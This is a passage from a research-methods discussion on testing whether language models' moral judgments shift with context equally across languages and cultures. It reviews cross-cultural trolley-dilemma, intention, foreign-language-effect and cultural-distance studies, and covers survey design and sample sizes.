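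But setting the limits is already a moral judgment, usually made by a developer. *Governing AI through character*, a study of Anthropic's public texts, uses the term "moral compression" for what happens when a company turns varied moral languages and disagreements into a portable principle or a score. The company's own judgments enter early, through its choice of principles, labels and thresholds. An evaluator who writes "at most 20%" also introduces their own judgment, on a smaller scale. Basic rights fit best within what Shweder called the ethic of autonomy, so the limits may carry some of the Western bias that local variation was supposed to correct.

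The usual reply is that people can accept a prohibition for different reasons. One person may oppose torture because it violates a right, and another because it degrades something holy. Most states have also ratified the main human rights treaties, so a designer can start from a list that no single company wrote. This works fairly well for identifying a few serious wrongs, but less well for applying the list, since governments that agree on the wording of a right often disagree about what it requires.

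Limits can also be a weak measure because they are too easy to satisfy. A model whose relational shift was zero in one language and 0.50 in another would pass if every answer stayed on the permitted side. Human rights don't settle whether someone should report a friend for stealing clothes, and many of the dilemmas in Contextual MoralChoice are similar. A designer who adopts this standard should list the dilemmas each limit applies to, because if only five of 300 qualify, the study has tested the model on only those five.

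### How sensitive should a model be at all?

A model that ignored context would have a shift of zero in every language, so equal shifts aren't enough. A designer also needs a view on how far a model should respond to context. Sauter and Schirmer discuss three positions on this in an appendix.

One option is for the model to refuse to answer moral dilemmas, which avoids the risk of biased or harmful advice. They consider this insufficient because people can get around refusals with creative prompts, and models that take part in decisions need to handle moral nuance.

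Under another position, which the paper calls "rigidly-objective", the model applies the same norms however someone frames the situation. This suits institutions that must treat identical cases identically, but the model may then overlook details that matter, such as whether an action is routine or urgently necessary. A model could ask clarifying questions, but the paper points out that this would not determine whose values it should apply to the answers.

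The remaining position is human-like sensitivity, where the model weighs details roughly as people would. This too requires deciding which people. Sauter and Schirmer add that current models aren't ready for human-like sensitivity, because theirs is a shallow reaction to salient wording. Without a control for irrelevant details, that claim is more a hypothesis than a finding.

On the fixed-rule position, the invented model may fail in both languages. If a family tie doesn't change the moral structure of the case, the correct shift is zero, and a shift of 0.10 is an error even if it is consistent across languages.

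*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) also centers on whether a detail alters the moral structure. According to the UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of a co-author's university, the roadmap separates moral performance, which means giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which means giving appropriate answers based on morally relevant considerations. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually acceptable when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues want evaluators to vary many such details in each question, some relevant and some not, and check whether the model distinguishes them.

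This check should come before any of the three standards. If changing the weekday shifts the model's judgment almost as much as adding a family tie does, equal shifts across languages would mean only that the model reacts to any edit in every language. Local reviewers should also check the details meant to be irrelevant. For example, the day of the week doesn't affect whether a lie is wrong, but it does affect whether someone who keeps the Sabbath should go to work.

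A model that passes could still get the right shifts for the wrong reasons. *Whose Alignment?* compared models on organizational decisions and found that, in one domain, their outputs were about equally accurate even when their scores for following the intended decision process were very different. A model could likewise arrive at a shift of 0.04 in B's language in several ways.

Morality varies across domains and cultures, which Haas and colleagues call the problem of pluralism. They don't expect a clever test to resolve it, and they suggest that the world may need a global initiative to develop culturally specific evaluations. This is a reason to collect local judgments, but it doesn't mean a model should always copy them.

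The right standard probably depends on what the model is for. Sauter and Schirmer contrast a legal system, which may need to mute its sensitivity to context and keep to the rules, with a personal assistant that reflects a particular value system. Equal shifts seem right for the legal system, at least within one jurisdiction. For a general-purpose assistant, different standards can apply to different prompts. When a prompt reveals only the user's language, equal shifts are the safer default, because the alternative is to guess. When the user asks how people in B would see something, local match is appropriate, since the question is about what people there think. In either case, the limits apply to the model's advice, but they shouldn't stop it from accurately reporting that most people in B would approve of something it won't recommend.

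## Choosing which contextual factors to vary

Contextual MoralChoice varies the consequences of breaking a rule, the vividness of the suffering and the relationship to the person helped. A new study could keep these three or add others, such as whether someone acted on purpose or whether an authority approved. Experiments with people in many societies help researchers choose factors because they indicate what shift in moral judgment to expect from each.

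If a contextual factor shifts people's moral judgments in the same direction wherever researchers have tested it, a model whose judgments shift the other way in Swahili probably has a problem with the translation or the language. If the factor shifts judgments in some societies but not in others, the model's answers might accurately reflect Swahili speakers' views, and only a survey of those speakers could show whether they do.

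Many cross-cultural findings are less useful here than they look because they compare judgments of the base scenario, not how those judgments shift when the context changes. For example, *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* cites studies in which Chinese participants were less utilitarian than Western ones, meaning less willing to harm one person for the sake of several.

### Personal force and harm as a means

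The largest cross-cultural experiments that measure shifts in moral judgment use trolley problems. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless the participant diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a bridge into its path. One person dies instead of five in both cases, but most people would divert the trolley and most would refuse to push the man. The footbridge dilemma differs in two details, since the participant uses personal force and the man's death is the means of saving the five instead of a side effect.

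*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports 70,000 responses to three such dilemmas in 10 languages. In the third, the loop dilemma, the side track rejoins the main one, so the trolley would still reach the five people if the man's body did not stop it. His death is therefore a means of saving them, but nobody pushes him. People in all 42 countries put the three dilemmas in the same order of acceptability.

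Acceptance of the sacrifice differed substantially between countries. According to *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, it was significantly lower in Eastern countries than in Western ones. Awad and colleagues also found that people tended to reject the sacrifice more where relational mobility is low, that is, where people have little freedom to replace their friends and partners.

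A universal order justifies a prediction about the direction of the shift between dilemmas, but not its size. Suppose that 80% of people in one country would divert the trolley and 20% would push the man, while in another 60% would divert it and 55% would push. Both countries rank the dilemmas the same way, but the shift is 60 points in the first and 5 in the second.

In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) looked separately at personal force and at whether the death is a means or a side effect. They repeated a 2009 experiment by the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues in 45 countries, which they grouped into Eastern, Southern and Western clusters. In every cluster, personal force made people less willing to sacrifice someone. Greene's group had also found that personal force matters more when the death is a means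 than when it is a side effect. Bago and colleagues found inconclusive evidence for this interaction in the Eastern and Southern clusters, where the result depended on which participants they excluded.

The study found no strong association between people's judgments and collectivism or individualism. This should discourage designers from using a population's reputation for collectivism to predict how its judgments will shift with context, a common shortcut in this literature.

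Small-scale societies don't follow a single pattern either. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study in which indigenous people from the remote Yalimo valley in Papua had a weaker preference for utilitarian judgments than Canadians. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of utilitarian solutions among horticulturalists in Nicaragua. Both findings concern levels of utilitarian judgment rather than sensitivity to context, but they make it hard to use "small-scale" as a predictor.

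A designer can use the stable order of the dilemmas even though its cause isn't clear. Awad and colleagues suggest that it comes from basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms, but *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they offer no supporting evidence. Every society might instead have a norm against laying hands on an innocent person.

The answers are also ambiguous. Someone who refuses to push one person to their death to save five may care less about the five lives, care more about the rule against killing, or dislike intervening at all. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes the CNI model, which separates these explanations by estimating a person's sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N) and general preference for inaction (I). Two populations whose answers shift equally with context could differ on all three.

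Personal force is missing from Contextual MoralChoice, although it has the best international support of any factor considered here. It would be a good check on the rest of a multilingual study. If a model distinguishes pushing from pulling a switch in English but not in Swahili, that is a reason to doubt its other Swahili results. The dilemmas would have to be new, though. Sauter and Schirmer avoided trolley problems because they are so widely discussed online that models have probably seen them in training and might repeat a familiar answer.

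These experiments provide little evidence about the consequentialist variation, because one person dies and five live in every version. *Moral Hypocrisy on the Basis of Construal Level* did vary the number of people saved, and its participants were more willing to act when the number was higher, with a similar effect in the switch and footbridge dilemmas. This supports the expected direction of the shift but doesn't show that it is equally large in different societies. Increasing the number of lives saved is also a cleaner manipulation than adding a clause about the good that breaking the rule would do, because the designer knows exactly how much the stakes have risen.

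### Whether the person meant it

Americans and Europeans usually judge a deliberate harm more severely than an accident, and psychologists widely assumed that everyone does. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) tested this assumption with a standardized method in ten societies. Eight were traditional small-scale societies, including hunter-gatherers, herders and horticulturalists, and two were Western, one urban and one rural.

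How much a person's intentions affected others' judgments of an act varied substantially between the societies Barrett and colleagues studied, and in some cases intentions played no role. The researchers also examined mitigating circumstances, so the finding is relevant to excuses more generally.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber disputes the result in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment*, citing "many serious theoretical and methodological weaknesses". Fieldwork from Madagascar gives a more specific reason for caution. In *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, Astuti and Bloch (2015) found that Malagasy people seem to ignore intention when they talk about incest. They say that catastrophe follows even if the couple did not know they were related, that punishment falls on innocent people, and that the whole community has to repair the damage.

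But the same people understand the role of intention when they reason about other wrongs, and Astuti and Bloch argue that they understand it in the case of incest too. In their view, people consider both whether the couple are to blame, which depends on what the couple knew, and what incest means for society, which doesn't. If a researcher asks only how bad the act was, people could answer in terms of what it means for society and so seem indifferent to intention.

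This objection doesn't show that Barrett and colleagues are wrong, since incest may be a special case. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* notes that people everywhere judge by actions and outcomes alone in some contexts, and that a society could in theory do so in all contexts. Societies might then differ mainly in which wrongs they judge this way. An evaluation that varies intention should therefore include several kinds of wrong, such as injury, theft and taboo-breaking, and ask about blame separately from badness.

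Testing intention would also need a different kind of question. Contextual MoralChoice tests what the model would do, and nobody can choose to do something by accident. Intention can only be a factor when the model judges what another person has done, for example on a five-point scale. The CPS formula would then have to use an average rating, or the share of "wrong" answers, instead of the probability of breaking the rule. Mitigating circumstances fit the existing format more easily, because a person who is deciding what to do can already be hungry or under threat.

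### Time, distance and authority

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people think moral rules hold everywhere. According to an influential theory pioneered by Elliot Turiel, adults distinguish moral rules from conventions. They think a convention, such as what to wear to school, depends on local practice and on what those in charge say, while a moral rule against harming people applies in all places and times, whatever any authority thinks of it.

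In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) predicted that people would care less about wrongs that happened long ago or far away, and would take account of what local authorities think. They reasoned that condemning others has drawbacks, and that most of its benefits, such as a good reputation and protection from similar treatment, come from one's own community. Construal Level Theory predicts the opposite effect for distance in time and space, on the grounds that people think about remote events more abstractly and so in more moral terms. Experiments with Israeli and Swedish students had supported this theory, but experiments in the United States and Serbia had not.

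They interviewed 237 adults in seven societies, with between 30 and 49 people in each.

| Society | Location | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Tsimane' | South America | 30 |
| Shuar | South America | 32 |
| Yasawa | Fiji | 49 |
| Karo Batak | Indonesia | 34 |
| Sursurunga | Melanesia | 30 |
| Storozhnitsa | Western Ukraine | 30 |
| Santa Monica and San José | California | 32 |

Each participant heard seven short stories about serious wrongs, including a theft from a stranger, an unprovoked attack on a wife, a bribed witness and a rape. They rated each act from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". They then rated it again under three suppositions: that a locally appropriate authority had said it was "not bad", that it had happened in the distant past, and that it had happened far away in another society. The analysis included only acts that the participant had first rated bad or extremely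 bad, about 95% of cases.

In all seven societies, people judged acts less severely when the acts were distant in time or space. An authority's approval had the same effect in four societies, and the other three showed non-significant trends in that direction. People still regarded the acts as bad. The shifts were largest among the Ukrainian villagers and smallest among the Yasawans, with Californians in the middle.

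The effect of context on each story varied widely between societies. The story about cheating a stranger at the market was among the least affected by context in the Shuar and Ukrainian samples, but among the most affected in the Yasawan, Tsimane' and Californian samples. A study with only one dilemma per factor could therefore have ranked these societies in almost any order.

One reason to doubt the size of these shifts is that participants may have reported how people in the past or in another society would see the act, instead of how they saw it themselves. Fessler and colleagues cannot exclude this, but they consider it unlikely. They point out that people tend to idealize the past, which should have made old wrongs look worse, and that reporting other people's views should have affected all the stories equally. The second reply is not very convincing, since a participant might well believe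 that earlier generations tolerated wife-beating but not theft.

The other problem is that the scale gave participants who first judged an act bad more room to soften their judgment than to harden it. Someone who started at "extremely bad" could only stay there or move towards "good", and someone who started at "bad" could move one step towards "extremely bad" or up to three the other way. Careless answers to the later questions would therefore have looked like parochialism. The three suppositions also always came in the same order. Neither problem easily explains why different stories changed people's judgments in different societies, but both could have inflated the average effect. A test on models can avoid them by presenting each version in a new session and including acts that most people consider only mildly wrong.

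Authority is the easiest of the three factors to add to a dilemma about what to do, because a village head or a religious leader can approve of an action beforehand. But developers train models to follow instructions, and the approval may work partly as an instruction, so a shift in a model's answer might reflect obedience to the prompt more than respect for the authority in the story. Adding the same approval from someone with no authority, such as a passing stranger, would help separate the two. Distance in space also fits this format, since the victim can live far away, but setting the action in the distant past does not, because the action would already have happened.

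### Who receives the help

The theories behind Contextual MoralChoice suggest that the relational variation should shift judgments in the same direction across cultures, but not necessarily by the same amount. Kin selection, the idea that evolution favors helping those who share one's genes, predicts that people everywhere will break rules more readily for relatives. Relationship regulation theory, which Sauter and Schirmer also draw on, holds that obligations depend on the roles people have towards each other. If societies attach different duties to being a cousin or a neighbor, the size of the shift should differ too.

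None of the experiments described so far tests this, because none replaced a stranger with a relative while keeping everything else the same. It is reasonable to predict that the shift will go in the same direction elsewhere, but there is much less reason to expect it to be 12 points, as it was in the English survey.

"Relationship" also covers several details. In Contextual MoralChoice, the person helped may be a brother, a best friend or the whole family, and all of these count towards one relational average. A population that gives great weight to kin and little to friends could have the same average as one that does the opposite. According to *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?*, Confucian culture defines a person's duties by status as well as closeness. The English dataset does not vary status, so it could not be used to detect a population, or a model, that would break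 a rule for an uncle but not for a nephew. Varying status would also add a factor that did not originate with Western participants.

Designers should also vary relationships with the victim or beneficiary separately from relationships with the wrongdoer. Making the beneficiary a friend gives a reason to break the rule, but making the wrongdoer a friend can make judgments more lenient or harsher. Loyalty favors leniency, as in the MoralChoice dilemma about a police officer whose best friend steals clothes. But psychologists have described a "black sheep effect", in which people judge members of their own group more extremely than outsiders, whether favorably or unfavorably. Fessler and colleagues report that most relevant studies found harsher judgments or punishments for the group's own members, among American, Japanese and German students and British schoolchildren. If a dataset mixed the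 two kinds of relationship, their effects could cancel out.

### Vivid descriptions of suffering

Predictions about the emotional variation have the weakest basis. None of the cross-cultural experiments above varied how vividly a scenario described the suffering, so they give no grounds for predicting whether the shift will be the same everywhere.

Even the direction of an emotional description's effect depends on what it emphasizes. Sauter and Schirmer cite one study in which vivid descriptions of the harm an action would directly cause made people keep to the rule, and another in which intensifying the victims' suffering made them more willing to break it. Their emotional variation describes only the suffering that breaking the rule would relieve, so they expected it to increase rule-breaking. A translation that described the harm done by breaking the rule more emotionally would work against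 this effect. In the hostage dilemma, for instance, a translator could choose a more brutal word for killing the gang's leader while leaving the hostages' screams unchanged.

A designer could still include this factor, but a difference between languages would be hard to interpret without human data from both populations.

### When only the language changes

Language itself can change people's moral judgments. In the foreign-language effect, people who read a dilemma in a language they learned later in life answer differently from people with the same background who read it in their native language.

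*Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa, Foucart et al., 2014) demonstrated this with the footbridge dilemma. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 317 people in the United States, Korea, France and Israel to read it in either their native language or a foreign one. In the native language, 20% would push the man, compared with 33% in the foreign language. The share was higher in the foreign language in all four groups, by amounts ranging from 7.5 points among Koreans reading English to 65 points among learners of Hebrew, of whom there were only 18. Without the Hebrew learners, the figures were 21% and 31%.

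This left open the possibility that each language brings its own cultural norms to mind. Spanish-speaking societies tend to be more collectivist, for example, so Spanish might make a reader think of the common good. The second experiment tested this by using both languages with two groups of students, 725 in total: native Spanish speakers who had learned English and native English speakers who had learned Spanish. The table gives the percentage who would push the man.

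| Students | Reading Spanish | Reading English |
|---|---|---|
| Native Spanish speakers | 19% | 47% |
| Native English speakers | 40% | 18% |

The students were more willing to push in whichever language was foreign to them. If Spanish itself made people more willing, both figures in the Spanish column would be high. The two groups gave nearly the same answer in their native languages, so a difference between Spanish- and English-speaking culture can't explain the effect. The students' upbringing and society stayed the same, and only the language of the question changed.

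The students also answered the switch dilemma, where language made almost no difference. In their native language 81% would divert the trolley, compared with 80% in a foreign one. Costa and colleagues used this to rule out random answers in the foreign language, which would have pulled the figure down towards 50%. Language also changed the size of a contextual shift. Going from the switch to the footbridge lowered acceptance by 63 points in the native language (81 to 18) but by only 36 in the foreign language (80 to 44). There was no difference in culture to explain this 27-point gap.

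In the experiment, all the students in a classroom read the dilemmas in the same language, but the statistical tests treated them as independent. If classes differed in other ways, the result is less certain than the very small p-values suggest.

Later research supports a smaller effect. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined 97 effect sizes from 46 samples with 9,672 participants. The average difference was 0.23 standard deviations overall and 0.32 in personal dilemmas, where the participant has to use direct force. The effect was not reliable in impersonal dilemmas (0.11) or everyday moral judgments (0.12). By a standard conversion, the 26-point difference in Costa and colleagues' second experiment corresponds to about 0.7, roughly twice the average for personal dilemmas.

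The way participants answered also mattered. In impersonal dilemmas, Zhu and colleagues found an effect of 0.27 when people used a multi-point scale but only 0.05 when they chose between two options. Human surveys that copy the two-option format of Contextual MoralChoice may therefore miss changes that are too small to reverse anyone's decision.

Researchers disagree about who is most susceptible to the foreign language effect. In Costa and colleagues' data, the effect was 32 points for less proficient readers and 20 for more proficient ones. Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura (2022), in *Not all bilinguals are the same*, likewise found fewer utilitarian choices at higher proficiency. But Circi, Gatti and colleagues (2021), in *The foreign language effect on decision-making*, found that proficiency made no difference across 38 experiments on moral decisions. They found that the similarity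 between the two languages did matter, whereas Zhu and colleagues found no significant role for language family.

*Bilinguals on the footbridge* (Teitelbaum Dorfman, Kogan and colleagues, 2024) reviews 57 experiments and partly reconciles the findings. Nearly 85% of experiments with personal dilemmas found the effect among people of intermediate proficiency, but results were inconsistent at high proficiency. With impersonal dilemmas, about 80% of experiments at the intermediate level found no effect. These percentages count significant results, which depend partly on sample size, so they are a rougher guide than pooled effect sizes. Teitelbaum Dorfman and colleagues also note that most studies relied on self-rated proficiency.

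The cause is equally unsettled. Costa and colleagues thought that a foreign language dampens the emotional reaction to pushing someone. *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* (Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian, 2015) found that a foreign language weakened emotions in both the switch and footbridge dilemmas but changed judgments only in the footbridge one, and that the weaker emotions did not account for the change. In further scenarios, language affected judgments when the proposed action broke a social or moral norm. Geipel and colleagues suggest that people have less access to norms in a language they did not grow up with. If so, Contextual MoralChoice is quite susceptible to the effect, because all its dilemmas offer an action that breaks a rule.

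Human participants in a cross-cultural comparison should therefore answer in their native language. If Kenyans and Americans both answer in English, they read identical words, but a foreign-language effect may distort how the Kenyans' judgments shift with context.

People can give different answers in two languages while belonging to one culture. So if a model's answers shift by 10 points in English and 4 in Swahili, this isn't yet evidence that the model has learned two moral cultures. The effect doesn't predict what a model will do, though, since a model has no childhood language in which it learned its norms.

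### A provisional selection

The three variations in Contextual MoralChoice are worth keeping for comparison with the English results, but none of them has the multi-country support that personal force has. A new study could reasonably use those three, separating kin from friends in the relational variation, and add personal force as a check and authority as a factor whose effect is likely to vary. Intention is worth adding if the study can also ask the model to judge other people's actions.

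In the table, "more" and "less" refer to rule-breaking when the model chooses an action, and to condemnation when it judges someone else's action.

| Factor | Expected direction | Support outside WEIRD samples | In Contextual MoralChoice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal force | Less rule-breaking | Strong for direction: present in Eastern, Southern and Western clusters across 45 countries | No |
| Harm as a means, combined with personal force | Force matters more when the death is a means | Inconclusive in Eastern and Southern countries | No |
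| Better consequences | More rule-breaking | Unknown for size; the multi-country trolley studies kept the outcome fixed | Yes |
| Close relationship to the person helped | More rule-breaking | Theory predicts the direction; size probably varies | Yes, but kin and friends share one average |
| Vivid description of suffering | More rule-breaking if breaking the rule would relieve the suffering | No basis for a prediction in the cross-cultural experiments above | Yes |
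| Harm done on purpose | More condemnation than for an accident | Disputed; the effect ranged from substantial to none across ten societies | No |
| Distance in time or space | Less condemnation | Moderate: same direction in seven societies, with small samples | No |
| Approval by an authority | Less condemnation | Moderate to weak: significant in four of seven societies | No |
| Foreign instead of native language | More acceptance of sacrifice, mainly in personal dilemmas | Small average effect; found in Korean and Chinese as well as European samples | No, all prompts are in English |

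## Choosing populations and collecting human judgments

Comparing a model's shift with people's requires a survey, and its designer must first decide whom to ask. Choosing a language isn't enough, because people who share a language can live in very different societies.

### A language is not a population

In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues surveyed about 205 adults in each of 19 countries. Participants rated how well statements about moral values described them on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the countries with the lowest and highest average loyalty scores within each language.

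| Language | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| English | New Zealand, 3.22 | Nigeria, 4.11 |
| Spanish (Latin America) | Chile, 3.45 | Mexico, 3.78 |
| French | Switzerland, 3.58 | France, 3.86 |
| Arabic | United Arab Emirates, 4.02 | Egypt, 4.42 |

The averages for New Zealand and Nigeria differ by about one standard deviation. Nigeria's average is much closer to Saudi Arabia's (4.20) than to New Zealand's, even though Nigerians and New Zealanders answered in the same language.

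These are attitudes, not shifts, but if New Zealanders and Nigerians also shifted by different amounts, a model's single CPS in English couldn't match both. India has the opposite problem because it has many languages. The label "Indian" doesn't identify which one the survey used, and "Hindi" leaves out much of the country.

A result's label should describe only what the study sampled. If only a model answered, it can be "Spanish prompts" but not "Hispanic morality". If people also answered, the label should give their language, location and recruitment method, as in "Spanish-speaking adults in Chile, online panel".

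### Ways to choose populations

The easiest way to choose populations is to use the languages the team speaks or the countries where a survey company has participants. This is reasonable for a pilot, but it leaves predictable gaps. Atari and colleagues started from a list of culturally varied countries and kept those where a company could recruit 200 people. None of the 19 countries is in South or Southeast Asia, although an earlier stage of their project included India.

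Choosing populations for geographic spread is a poor way to get cultural variety. Australia, for example, is far from the United States but culturally very close to it. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, found correlations of only 0.21 to 0.29 between countries' geographic and cultural distances from the United States. The correlations between linguistic and cultural distance were 0.14 and −0.17, neither distinguishable from zero.

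Their measure of cultural distance uses the World Values Survey, which asks nationally representative samples about their values, beliefs and behavior. They took the answers of 170,247 people in 80 countries, collected between 2005 and 2014, and applied the fixation index, a statistic that geneticists use to measure how separate two populations are. Each survey question plays the part of a location in the genome, and each answer plays the part of a gene variant. For one question, the distance is

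F = (H_T − H_g) / H_T

H_T is the probability that two people drawn at random from the combined populations give different answers. H_g is the same probability for two people from the same population.

Suppose populations A and B are the same size, and 70% of A and 30% of B answer yes. In the combined population 50% say yes, so H_T = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. Within each population, H_g = 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. The distance is (0.50 − 0.42) / 0.50 = 0.16. It would be 0 if the populations answered identically, and 1 if everyone in A said yes and everyone in B said no.

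The overall distance between two countries is the average over all the questions. Muthukrishna and colleagues first merged answers such as "very important" and "rather important", so that a national habit of choosing extreme answers wouldn't count as a difference in values. On this scale, Canada is 0.026 from the United States, New Zealand 0.053, India 0.093, Japan 0.115, Nigeria 0.130 and China 0.150. Egypt is the farthest, at 0.234.

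The index can show that people disagree more within one country than within another, which comparing national averages can hide. Brazil and Turkey score nearly the same on a widely used scale of individualism (38 and 37), but Brazilians vary more in their beliefs and values than people in Turkey do.

The index also has limits as a guide to choosing populations. Two countries equally far from the United States need not resemble each other. Sweden and Colombia are about equally far from the United States, and about equally far from China, yet they are 0.261 apart, which is more than the distance between the United States and Egypt. A national figure also hides differences between regions. Muthukrishna and colleagues put the average distance between regions at 0.01 in the United States and 0.11 in India, which is slightly more than the distance between India as a whole and the United States.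 Finally, the index averages over many topics, most of which have little to do with breaking a rule for a relative, but researchers can calculate it for selected questions instead, such as those about family.

The remaining option is to name a predictor before collecting any data and choose populations that differ in it. A designer might expect larger relational shifts where relational mobility is low, because people who can't easily replace their relationships have more to lose by failing a relative. This is only a hypothesis, but it could turn out to be wrong, so testing it is more informative than collecting data from six countries and explaining their differences afterwards. Using a predictor is worth the extra work if the goal is to explain differences between populations, but choosing populations by cultural distance is enough if the goal is only to find out whether the English result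 is unusual.

### Six pairs for the relational shift

Suppose a designer wants to know whether changing the beneficiary from a stranger to a close relative shifts judgments equally in different populations. The designer could predict in writing that the farther a population is from the United States on the index's family questions, the more its shift will differ from the American shift. The designer would have to calculate the distances for those questions, so the table gives the published overall distances as a provisional guide.

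| Language and population | Distance from the United States | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| English, United States | 0 | Reference point; most annotators of the original dilemmas lived there |
| Spanish, Chile | 0.078 | Shares a language with Mexico |
| Spanish, Mexico | 0.077 | Shares a language with Chile |
| Japanese, Japan | 0.115 | Rich and democratic but not Western; the language belongs largely to one country |
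| Hindi, Uttar Pradesh | 0.093 (all of India) | Names one state because India's regions differ so much |
| Arabic, Egypt | 0.234 | Farthest country on the index |

Chile and Mexico are almost equally distant from the United States culturally, so a researcher choosing countries by that distance alone would treat them as interchangeable. In the survey by Atari and colleagues, both averaged 3.77 for care, but Mexicans scored higher on loyalty (3.78 against 3.45) and authority (3.94 against 3.67). The authority score includes a statement about obeying one's parents, which gives a modest reason to expect a larger relational shift in Mexico. The loyalty score is less relevant than its name suggests, because its statements mention country, community and sports teams but not family.

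If Chileans and Mexicans shift by the same amount, the designer can reasonably use one Spanish benchmark for both countries. If they don't, the designer should report how far the model is from each.

Comparing the United States with Nigeria would give a starker cultural contrast within one language. But many Nigerians learned English as an additional language, so the foreign-language effect could produce a difference that looks cultural. Comparing Chile with Mexico largely avoids this problem because most people in both countries grew up speaking Spanish. Egypt has a milder version of the problem because formal written Arabic differs from what Egyptians speak at home.

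The set contains no population from sub-Saharan Africa. Swahili speakers would be an obvious addition, but the published index has no figure for Kenya or Tanzania. A designer whose model serves Swahili speakers should include them anyway, replacing Japan if the budget allows only six populations.

### Recruiting the participants

Online panels of paid survey takers are the quickest source of human judgments. Atari and colleagues used one with quotas for age, gender and political orientation. A quota fixes how many people from each group take part, but it doesn't make them typical of that group. A 60-year-old Egyptian woman who regularly fills in online surveys counts toward the same quotas as one who has never used the internet would. The researchers acknowledged that their participants were those "educated enough to complete the surveys online", according to PsyPost's *Decoding morality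 across cultures* (2024). Nautilus' *The Cultural Distances Between Us* reports a similar complaint from Muthukrishna, that online convenience samples from around the world are only superficially diverse.

The quotas can also fall short. Women made up 38% of the Peruvian sample and 41% of the Nigerian one. The Egyptian participants averaged 44.8 years old, the same as the Irish, although Egypt's population is considerably younger. A new study should add quotas for education and for urban and rural residence, and report any it couldn't fill. It should also record each participant's first language. The published table lists Spanish as the language of the Moroccan sample, which is probably a mistake, but readers can't check this without such a record.

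To reach people outside the panels, researchers usually send interviewers to randomly chosen households or work with local universities and community organizations, which costs far more per person. Fessler and colleagues interviewed 237 adults across seven societies, enough to find shifts in the same direction but too few to measure their sizes precisely. One compromise is to recruit most participants online and interview a smaller offline group in each country. If the two groups' judgments shift by clearly different amounts, the online result doesn't represent the country.

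Participants who can't read comfortably need to hear the dilemmas. A recording is better than a live reading because an interviewer may put more feeling into the victim's pleas in one village than in another. Listeners also have to remember the whole scenario, so they should be able to replay it. Asking them who would receive the help can check whether they noticed the detail that changed. Privacy is especially important for the relational variation, because someone whose brother is in the room may not want to say that they would refuse to break the law for him. To answer privately, participants could point to one of two pictures that the interviewer can't see.

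If Egyptians listen to a recording and Americans read a text, a difference in their judgments may come from the format. Researchers can test for this by randomly assigning some literate participants in each country to the recorded version.

Payment should reflect local wages and the length of the survey, but it shouldn't be so high that people feel unable to refuse. Sometimes researchers can't pay at all. Atari and colleagues planned for 200 participants in Iran but stopped at 100 because economic sanctions prevented payment and the survey was long.

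The researchers who ran the 19-country survey report approval from their own university's ethics board. Studies that use moral dilemmas also need local review. A question about smuggling medicine or disobeying a soldier may be harmless in California but could put a participant at risk elsewhere if the authorities obtained the answers. Local reviewers are more likely to know which questions carry that risk and whether a written consent form would alarm people.

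### One version per participant

A participant who reads about smuggling medicine for a stranger and then for their own child can see what the researcher is testing. They may repeat their first answer to appear consistent, which shrinks the shift, or change it because the contrast seems to call for a change, which exaggerates the shift. If one reaction is more common in Japan and the other in Mexico, the study will find a difference in shifts that doesn't reflect how people judge either case alone. Sauter and Schirmer avoided this by showing each person only one version of each dilemma.

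The cost is a larger sample. When different people judge the two versions, the standard error of the CPS for one dilemma is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who would break the rule in the base scenario and the variation, and n is the number of people per version. With both shares near 0.5, a standard error of 0.05 requires n = 200, or 400 people in total. If the same people judged both versions and their two answers had a correlation of 0.5, 100 people would be enough, because stable personal differences partly cancel out.

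Each participant can judge many dilemmas while seeing only one version of each. With 20 dilemmas, half of the participants could see the base scenario for the first ten and the relational variation for the rest, while the other half see the reverse. This would let 400 people in each population provide data on how judgments shift between the two versions of all 20 dilemmas. Six populations would need 2,400 people, or 4,800 if the study also included the emotional and consequentialist variations.

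Estimating only the average shift over all the dilemmas takes fewer people. Panels of the size that Atari and colleagues used, split between two versions, would give about 100 people per version and a standard error of 0.07 for the shift in each dilemma. The number of people needed to compare populations with adequate statistical power depends on the smallest difference in shifts worth detecting.

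### What existing surveys can supply

Existing surveys can help researchers choose populations but can't replace collecting new judgments. The World Values Survey, for example, covers divorce, euthanasia and much else, but it doesn't randomly assign half of its respondents to questions about a stranger and the other half to questions about a relative, so it can't provide a CPS.

The revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-2), developed by Atari and colleagues, uses 36 statements to measure six concerns: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to what they contribute), loyalty, authority and purity. Its scores are averages of general attitudes, so they don't show how much a detail such as an elder's approval would shift a decision.

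The MFQ-2 is better suited to international comparison than its predecessor, whose short form failed a test of measurement equivalence across 27 countries. Atari and colleagues tested whether each MFQ-2 statement related to its underlying concern in the same way in every country, allowing at most 25% of parameters to differ. Five of the six concerns met this threshold, but for purity, 39.5% of one type of parameter differed. Purity, the concern that the questionnaire measures least consistently, also had the strongest correlation with cultural distance from the United States (0.43).

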